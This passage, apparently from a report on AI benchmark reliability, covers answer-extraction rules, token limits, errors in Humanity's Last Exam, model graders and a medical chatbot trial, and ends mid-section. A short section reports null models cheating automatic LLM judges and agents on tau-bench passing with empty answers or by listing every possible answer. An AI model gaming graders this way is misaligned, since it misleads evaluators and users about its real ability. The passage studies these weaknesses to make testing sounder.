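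This is good evidence that developers do not grossly exaggerate their scores, for example by reporting the majority answer from many attempts as if it came from one. It is weaker evidence against small exaggerations, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Much of that margin reflects uncertainty about which questions are in the test, which is irrelevant here because both sides used the same questions.

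For the same reason, the comparison cannot rule out contamination. Suppose a model had memorised the answers to 20 of the 198 questions and could not have solved those 20 otherwise. Its score would be about 10 points too high in both the developer's run and Epoch AI's, so the two would still agree. Detecting this would take new questions, written and checked in the same way as the originals but never published.

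## The same outputs with different scores: marking by pattern matching

Even an exam with fresh questions gives a wrong score if the software misreads the answers, for example by picking out an option that the model mentioned but rejected.

### How a rule finds the answer

Suppose a model responds to the flask question, where the correct option is C, as follows:

> The answer cannot be B, because heating a sealed gas raises its pressure. D would be right if pressure grew with the square of the temperature. It grows in direct proportion, so the answer is (C).

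A regular expression describes, character by character, the text that a program should look for. Here is what three of them find in this response:

| Regular expression | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `answer is \(?([A-D])\)?` | "answer is" and a letter, with or without brackets | C |
| `\b[A-D]\b` (first match) | The first capital letter from A to D that stands alone | B |
| `Final answer:\s*([A-D])` | "Final answer:" and a letter | Nothing |

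With the first rule, the program searches the response for "answer is". The opening sentence doesn't match because "answer" is followed by "cannot", but the last sentence contains the whole phrase. The code `\(?` allows for an opening bracket, `[A-D]` accepts any capital letter from A to D, and the plain round brackets mark that letter as the part to keep. The program keeps C, which matches the answer key.

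The second rule returns an option the model had rejected, and the third requires a phrase the model never wrote, so a correct response scores zero under either rule.

The first rule can also fail. If the response had begun "At first sight the answer is B", the rule would have returned B. Taking the last match instead would fix that, but it would wrongly return D for a response that ends "Anyone who thinks the answer is D has squared the ratio".

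Testers therefore often try several rules in turn. MMLU-Pro's software, as Nowak and colleagues describe it, looks for "answer is" and a letter, then for "Answer:" and a letter, then for the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. If it still has no answer, it picks an option at random. The third rule can mistake the English word "I" for an option. If the first two rules had failed, a response that ended "I am not certain" would be marked as choosing option I.

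### One set of answers, three scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the marking rule alone. He had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K once, using at most 512 tokens per response and always choosing the most probable next token. He then marked the same responses with three different rules for finding the answer, which in GSM8K is a number instead of a multiple-choice letter.

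| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The loosest rule did worst because it often picked up the result of an intermediate step. If a solution works out 3 × 4 = 12 on the way to a total of 60, a rule that looks for equals signs can return 12. The "####" rule missed some answers because the model kept writing after the marker or gave its final value later.

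A tester who read a few dozen marked responses would notice how bad the third rule is. The 2.5-point gap between the other two is more worrying, because both rules are reasonable and neither score looks wrong. Elsewhere in the book, Verma reports 92.04% for the same model, problems and token limit, under a rule he also calls strict. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or the exact wording of the rule.

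### How often the software finds nothing

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested pattern matching on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to finish with "Final answer: X" and allowed 2,048 tokens per response. For comparison, a large language model marked the same responses against the answer key. It agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 responses.

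The table shows five of the 36 models. The last two columns show how much each model's MMLU score and its rank among all 36 changed when answers were marked by pattern matching instead of by the language model.

| Model | Unreadable on GPQA | Unreadable on MMLU | MMLU score | MMLU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.9% | 0.0% | −12.3 points | 4 places lower |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.6% | 0.1% | +0.3 points | 4 places higher |
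| Qwen3 32B | 7.8% | 0.1% | −27.9 points | 19 places lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.2% | 2.6% | −26.4 points | 9 places lower |
| OLMo 3 32B | 51.1% | 1.6% | −1.6 points | 4 places higher |

The failure rate depends on the test as well as the model. OLMo 3 32B nearly always gave a readable answer on MMLU but failed to give one on half of the GPQA questions, probably because it ran out of tokens on the harder questions. Llama 3 70B's responses were unreadable on 92.1% of the MATH competition problems, compared with 18.5% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Since the two models are from the same family, it seems more likely that the larger one ended its answers in a different format than that it ran out of tokens.

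A score can be wrong even when the software rarely fails to find an answer. It found a final answer in 99.9% of Qwen3 32B's MMLU responses, yet the model lost almost 28 points. The published rule keeps everything after "Final answer:", and the software then requires an exact match with the letter in the key. An answer such as "Final answer: C) It doubles" would therefore be marked wrong even if C were correct, and this probably happened to many of Qwen's answers. A rule that kept only the letter would avoid this, so the loss comes from one badly chosen rule rather than from pattern matching in general.

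Testers could make responses easier to read by asking for only the answer, but then the model cannot reason in writing first. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this, average accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 59.4% on MMLU, but from 73.6% to 43.1% on GSM8K.

### Answers that the limit cuts off

A model that reaches its token limit before it states an answer usually scores zero on the question, however good its reasoning was. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with limits from 8 to 1,024 tokens. With 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of responses and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.18%. Raising the limit to 4,096 in a further run brought no improvement, and the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

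The same fault can make a leading model look like a poor one. For *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) gave GPQA Diamond to twelve models in June 2026 to check a new benchmark against it. He switched off their separate reasoning mode, but they still wrote out their working before answering. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 responses were unreadable. Nordfors counted these as wrong, so the model scored 41.4% (82 correct answers), below the final scores of all eleven other models, including GPT-4o mini.

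Nordfors raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated only the questions with unreadable responses. This time 90 of the 103 responses were readable, and 78 of those were correct. Gemini's score rose to 80.81%, the highest of the twelve, even though the 13 responses that were still unreadable counted as wrong. If all 13 had been correct, it would have scored 87.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 50 unreadable responses at first, and its score rose from 61.1% to 72.2%.

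There is little sign that repeating only some of the questions inflated Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. It got 86.7% of the newly readable answers right, about the same as its 86.3% on those that were readable the first time.

### Which models gain

Let u be the share of responses that the software cannot read, a the accuracy on the rest, and g the chance that an unreadable response earns the point anyway. The score is then

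s = (1 − u)a + ug.

Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the scoring software can't read 1% of one model's responses and 20% of the other's. If unreadable responses count as wrong (g = 0), the models score 79.2% and 64%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from how they write their answers. A model has an advantage if its developer trained it to end its responses with the phrase the software expects.

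Following a format is useful when another program has to read the output, but MMLU and GPQA are supposed to measure knowledge, so a score that also depends on formatting has lower construct validity.

If the software picks a random letter when it finds no answer, g is 1/c for a question with c options. On a four-option test, the second model's score rises from 64% to 69%. In Nordfors's first run, picking a random letter for each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 103 unreadable responses would have added about 26 correct answers and raised its score from 41% to 54%. The extra points reflect no knowledge, and the random letters hide the fault because the results then show an answer to every question. With ten options, as on most of MMLU-Pro, the fallback adds only a tenth of a point for each percentage point of unreadable responses.

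### The leaderboard dispute of 2023

Differences in marking caused a public dispute in 2023, when users noticed that Hugging Face's leaderboard gave LLaMA 65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. The leaderboard's score was the 48.8% mentioned earlier, which came from comparing the probabilities of the full answers. The gap came from the choice of scoring method rather than a faulty regular expression, but the effect was the same, because readers were comparing MMLU scores that measured different things.

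Verma found a similar problem in a 2025 model, Qwen3-14B. On 1,000 MMLU questions, it scored between 75.2% and 77.2% with three compatible scoring methods. It scored only 21.1% when the software added a chat template, the fixed text that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and then compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply. An answer letter did not reliably belong in that position. The gap between comparing probabilities this way and reading a written answer was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B, so no single correction would suit every model.

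### When the problem still matters

Most current models follow the requested format nearly all the time. Nowak and colleagues counted how often each of their rules was needed on MMLU-Pro, using a prompt that asked for the full text of the chosen option. For ten of 13 open models, the first rule found an answer in more than 95% of responses. The exceptions were GPT-OSS 20B (92%) and two small models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs (73% and 84%), which often left out spaces. In Nordfors's final results, a second, independently written program marked every response from ten of the twelve models the same way as the first. Most of its disagreements on the other two, both Gemini models, arose because it could not read answers inside a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final result in mathematics.

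Misreading answers mostly lowers scores, which is a good reason to doubt that it explains the high scores on MMLU and GPQA. The leading models also miss few points, so misreading can't be lowering their scores by much. It matters more when a model scores unexpectedly low, when it reasons at length under a tight token limit, or when its usual answer format differs from the one the software expects.

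The marking method also matters when the leaders are close together. On GPQA Diamond, three misread answers are enough to cover the gap between first and fifth place on Vals AI's final leaderboard. When Nordfors accepted only answers the model stated explicitly at the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.81% to 77.27%. That put it behind Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed at 78.79%.

To let outsiders check a score, a tester needs to publish:

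- the full prompt, including the requested format and any solved examples in their original order (Verma moved Qwen3-8B's MMLU score between 35.8% and 69.8% just by reordering the same five examples);
- the token limit and the share of responses that reached it;
- the exact rules, the order in which the software tries them, and how it treats brackets, units and different ways of writing the same number;
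- the share of responses that no rule could read, and whether these counted as wrong, received a random letter or led to a second attempt.

The raw responses are even more useful, because anyone can mark them again with a different rule. Nordfors released all of his, along with a script that recalculates every score in about a minute without rerunning the models.

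## Humanity's Last Exam: short answers marked by another model

Tests with short written answers often use a model as the grader, because a text pattern that can pick out a multiple-choice letter can't establish that "twice the initial value" and "it doubles" mean the same thing. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because the best models had saturated MMLU and similar exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in January 2025, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature* a year later.

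A score on HLE can be wrong because the answer key contains errors or because the grader misjudges whether an answer matches the key. So far, errors in the key have been the bigger problem.

### Questions that models had failed

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. In other subjects, one question requires the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, and another requires a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

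Contributors first had to test their questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a written answer passed only if no model answered it correctly, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organisers then narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which they selected the public exam and a private set. The reviewers checked that questions followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify each solution in full.

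Like the filter behind MMLU-Pro, this one tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, so a low error rate among submissions can become a high one among the questions that survive. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed all of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%. Nobody knows the real share, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

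After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), these changes left models' scores about the same. The exam reached its final 2,500 questions in April 2025.

### From 3% to 40%

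GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These four were bound to score low because the organisers had used them to filter the questions. They scored above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, which is better evidence that the exam was hard for models of that time.

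Scores then rose quickly. The *Nature* paper gives 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reported 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the questions without images. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and probably score higher.

Models also have to state how confident they are in each answer. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between that stated confidence and the model's actual accuracy. It was 89% for GPT-4o, which was almost certain of answers that were almost always wrong, and 50% for GPT-5.

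### The dispute over biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

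The exam's makers responded with their own figures. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, expert reviewers disputed about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The makers describe the stricter test as close to FutureHouse's method and result. For the whole public exam, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on an audit in which students from leading American universities worked through 200 questions. Organisers, contributors and auditors then discussed the disputed questions until they agreed. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

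The exam's makers have a good argument for using several reviewers, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Their other two arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which are hard for outsiders to confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions only ask for the most plausible option. But the same paper describes every answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. A model that gives the best answer in the published literature can be marked wrong if the answer key depends on an unpublished experiment.

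### Repairing the whole exam

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed each question, and leading models each attempted it eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions were faulty. When a faulty question seemed repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

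The researchers passed only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were revised or left uncertain cannot all be counted as wrong. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in marking, and the uncertain group included questions that the researchers lacked the expertise to settle.

The scores better indicate how many questions had faults that affected marking. The table shows results on the questions without images, and its last column covers only those whose wording or answer changed.

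| Model | Original exam | Repaired exam | Rise on changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 29.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 30.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 38.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 34.0 points |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 34.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 39.6 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 34.8 points |

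GPT-5.2 gained 10.0 points overall and 38.0 points on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 10.0/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation also gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. This suggests that Zhai and colleagues judged about a quarter of the exam's questions to have a fault in the wording or the answer.

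That is well above the makers' 15.4%, and the repair method may explain part of the difference. The team used models' answers to help find faulty questions and sometimes to suggest corrections, so the new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3 Max gained slightly less than average.

Some corrections are debatable too. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question is what share of the draft should be expected to be accepted if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer who measured the rate on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

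The repairs raised every model's score and separated two tied models, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. As with MMLU, there is more evidence that faulty questions lower scores than that they change the ranking of the leading models.

Faulty questions also lower the score a perfect candidate would get. If that candidate lost every question in the makers' 15.4%, it would score about 85%. If 26% of the questions are faulty and the candidate matched the key on a fifth of those, about as often as the best models did, it would score 79%. A model that scores near 80% on the original exam could therefore be close to the maximum. The makers plan to keep updating a separate version, HLE-Rolling, and to move researchers to it when models approach that limit.

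### What the grader has to do

OpenAI's o3-mini graded the responses for the scores in the *Nature* paper. It received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response. It first copied out the final answer, or wrote "None" if the response contained no single exact answer. It then decided whether that answer matched the reference, accepting equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and small numerical differences.

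The grader had instructions not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, so it marked responses against the answer key even when the key was wrong. Models would have lost the same points on the faulty questions even with a better grader.

### How often graders agree with people

Chandak and colleagues tested whether models can mark short answers. They collected about 800 free-form responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. Two of the researchers independently compared every response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators when needed. The analysis covers only the filtered questions described earlier, which have a single correct answer even without the options.

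The share of identical verdicts can make a useless grader look good. If people accept 70% of responses, a grader that accepts everything will agree with them 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Pₒ is the share of identical verdicts, Pₑ is the share expected by chance, and m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so pi is (0.70 − 0.745)/0.255, or −0.18, which is worse than chance.

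The researchers also tested marking methods on hard questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check answers to these questions reliably, so they used its results as the standard. All the answers being marked came from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Reference-free judging by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
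| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of the options | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. DeepSeek v3 has several hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3 1.7B, but it graded much worse without the reference answer than Qwen3 1.7B did with it.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where human grades were the standard, the methods ranked in broadly the same order. The larger models that graded with the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3 4B came close. Models that graded without the reference answer matched the human grades less well, and multiple-choice scoring did worse still.

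In 85% of the disagreements on MATH, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the answer. The low figures for multiple choice therefore do not mean that the software marked the letters badly. Chandak and colleagues accept that a multiple-choice exam reliably measures performance on multiple-choice exams.

Models that judged responses without a reference answer were too lenient. More than 80% of the errors DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made in this role were wrong answers they accepted. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such judges often accept a response that looks right without checking it closely. To do better, a judge may have to solve the problem itself. Qwen models judged answer options one at a time about as well as they produced answers, and the smaller models did worse at judging.

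Even with a reference answer, some models grade poorly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave several models the reference answer and compared their verdicts with those of a large grader that they had checked against people. Qwen3 0.6B matched the large grader on 50.2% of MMLU responses, no better than chance, while Qwen3 14B matched it on 98.6%. A model smaller than both, which they had trained specifically for marking, reached 98.5%. Agreement also depended on the test, and Qwen3 14B matched the large grader on only 81.1% of responses to SQuAD, which asks for answers from a given passage.

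Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models with answer matching cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, even with DeepSeek v3 as the grader. Models write longer responses when given options, and the extra text usually costs more than the grading.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the true share of correct answers, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score is then

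s = pa + (1 − p)b.

Take a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

The errors raise low scores, because a model with a low score gives many wrong answers that the grader might accept, and they reduce high scores. With these values, the two effects cancel out at a true score of two-thirds. The errors also shrink the gap between any two models to 85% of its real size, because the observed score rises by only a − b for each point of true score.

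On a very hard exam, a grader distorts scores mainly by accepting wrong answers. A grader that accepted 10% of them would roughly quadruple a true score of 3%. The first HLE scores show that o3-mini was much stricter than that. As long as a grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot be higher than the observed score. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, so o3-mini accepted at most about 3% of GPT-4o's wrong answers. This method is much less informative for newer models, because a score of 40% is compatible with a much more lenient grader. It also does not show how many right answers o3-mini rejected.

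A tester who knows a and b can work backwards to the true score:

p = (s − b)/(a − b).

An observed score of 44% corrects to (0.44 − 0.10)/0.85, or 40%. To estimate a and b, people have to mark a sample of responses by hand, and a small sample is not enough. If they check 100 wrong answers and the grader accepted ten, the true value of b could plausibly be from 4% to 16%, which puts the corrected score between 35% and 44%. The correction could then add more uncertainty than the original error caused.

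If a and b are the same for every model, grading errors don't change the expected ranking. They can change it if the grader treats models differently:

| | True score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 90% | 5% | 73.0% |
| Model Y | 76% | 97% | 15% | 77.3% |

Model X appears four points worse than Model Y when it is actually four points better. This could happen if X gives terse answers in unusual notation, while Y writes fluent explanations that make its mistakes look plausible. An average error rate across all models would not reveal the problem, so testers need to check a sample of responses from each model.

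### Answers written to please the grader

In their agreement study, Chandak and colleagues used ordinary model responses and did not test deliberate attempts to manipulate the grader. They warn that developers will optimise for any widely used scoring method.

Model judges are known to be vulnerable to cheating when they have no reference answer to compare against. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues, *Cheating automatic LLM benchmarks*, in which "null models" achieved high win rates despite giving the same response to every question.

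A reference answer makes this kind of cheating harder, since the response has to contain something that matches it. A model could still give a vague answer or list several possible answers, and whether the grader accepts this depends on its instructions. Chandak and colleagues told their grader that a response could include additional correct answers as long as it covered the reference. HLE's instructions are stricter because the grader must first extract a single exact answer.

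Marking programs that don't use a model can have the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench, a test of AI agents that deal with customers, counted some empty responses as successful and let agents list every possible answer. The paper estimates that these flaws overstated performance by 38% and 40% respectively. In WebArena, a test of using websites, an unvalidated model grader overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

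A grader may also favour its own responses or ones written in a similar style. Chandak and colleagues describe this self-preference as a significant problem for judges without a reference answer. They saw no sign of it when DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 4B each graded with reference answers, and changing the grader did not significantly change any model's rank. This result is reassuring for short answers, where style matters little, but it covers only three graders.

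An OpenAI model marks the HLE answers of OpenAI's models, though nothing in the published results shows that this helped them. An easy way to check would be to have another company's model mark the same responses. Chandak and colleagues also suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside graded ones, because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong letter count as correct. If a model does well only when another model marks its answers, there is reason to doubt the graded score.

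### Answers that have no single correct form

Answer matching works only if every correct response means the same thing as the reference. If the task is to name a prime number above 1,000, the reference might be 1,009 and a model might answer 1,013. A grader that only compares the two would reject this correct answer; it would need to check whether 1,013 is prime. The same problem arises with summaries, translations and medical advice, which can be good in many different ways.

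For such tasks, testers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A model grader decides whether the response meets each one. For example, advice about chest pain might earn points for telling the person to seek urgent care and for asking how long the pain has lasted. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses this approach.

The error formula applies to each criterion. Suppose a response meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, and the grader accepts 95% of the criteria that are met and 10% of those that are not. The expected score is 61%, close to the true 60%. If the grader accepts 30% of unmet criteria, as a lenient one might, the expected score is 69%. Adding more criteria reduces random error but not the bias caused by leniency.

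Checking a rubric grader is also harder because experts often disagree about long answers. The *Nature* paper notes that physicians frequently disagree on complex health topics. Suppose two experts each give the right verdict on a criterion 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

A model grader as accurate as the experts would then agree with either of them about 75% of the time, and even a perfect grader would agree only 85% of the time. Agreement of 75% would be poor for marking short answers against a key, but here it would match the rate at which the experts agree with each other. Readers can interpret such a figure only if testers also report the experts' agreement rate on the same responses.

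## Medical exams and members of the public seeking advice

Language models now pass medical licensing exams easily. Gemini Deep Research scored 97% without web search on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions with a pass mark of about 60%. But a member of the public who asks a chatbot about their symptoms has to decide, without medical training, what to tell it and what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how well this works.

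### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with a health problem, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario includes details about the person's life that are irrelevant to the illness, so participants have to work out what matters.

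The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before replying. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and the trial continued until every group had given 600 responses.

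Participants first chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the option the three doctors had all agreed on, so guessing would score 20%.

Participants then listed, in their own words, all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had each written down plausible diagnoses, and their combined lists formed the answer key. A response earned the point if it named at least one condition on the key, with no penalty for wrong suggestions. The scoring software allowed for misspellings. In a sample of 200 responses that people had also marked, it made four errors, accepting two wrong responses and rejecting two correct ones.

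### What the models knew and what people got from them

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
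| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose a course of action that matched how urgently the person needed help in only 56.3%.

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% for the control group, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13. Participants chose the correct course of action in 43.0% of cases overall, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

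A model's ability, the result its users get and the benefit it brings them are therefore separate quantities. For naming conditions, the ability was 94.9% and the result was at most 34.5%. The benefit is the users' result minus what similar people achieve without the model:

34.5% − 47% ≈ −13 points.

An exam measures only the ability, but anyone deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to patients needs to know the benefit.

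The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may overstate how much people lost, because the scoring rule favors long lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. If each condition on a list had an independent 40% chance of matching the answer key, a list of five would earn the point 92% of the time, compared with 40% for a single guess. If the models gave longer lists than people did, that would widen the gap. The comparison with the control group is less affected, since people wrote the answers in both groups.

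### How the right answers got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

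Two participants given the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed, but the researchers present the different advice as inconsistency in the model. Even without that detail, the other symptoms can indicate meningitis, so GPT-4o should have asked more questions or sent both people to hospital.

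More right answers disappeared after the model had suggested them. The share of cases with a relevant condition fell from 69% in the conversations to at most 34.5% in the final answers. The whole sequence is roughly

94.9% × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 34%,

where 0.72 is the share that survived the conversation and 0.50 the share that survived the participant's choice. Some participants may have named a condition that the model never mentioned, so they may have taken up fewer than half of the correct suggestions.

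Participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details.

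A reply can also contain good information without making clear what to do. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, the response to a vague question about dizziness recommends self-care, lists circumstances that call for urgent care and asks for more information. A grader using a rubric like HealthBench's could award points for each of these, but the person may still not know whether to stay at home.

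Participants may not have noticed that the chatbot had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

### Exam scores did not predict users' results

The trial directly tested whether exam scores predict results with users. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

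The exam score was higher than participants' accuracy on conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy on courses of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Across the scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

The higher exam scores are unsurprising, since picking an option on an exam is a different task from diagnosing a case. The missing correlation is more informative, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Tinnitus had only six exam questions, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points. The comparison was also between topics, so it shows that people did not do reliably better in scenarios on topics where the model had high exam scores. Three models are too few to establish whether a model with a higher overall exam score would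 help its users more.

Exam questions supply the patient's history already written up, so they leave out the work doctors do to gather it by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and a case that is ready to be solved. Much of the information doctors need comes from taking the history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

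Language models did not work well here as a cheap replacement for patients in testing the interview. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both better than real people. They also behaved too uniformly, with either all ten or none choosing the right course of action in 26 of the 30 combinations.

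Simulated results predicted real ones only weakly. On courses of action, a simulated score 10 points higher was associated with a real score about 3 points higher among GPT-4o users. The relationship was similar or weaker for the other two models, and the margins of error included zero. There was no relationship for naming conditions.

### Exam questions with a false sentence added

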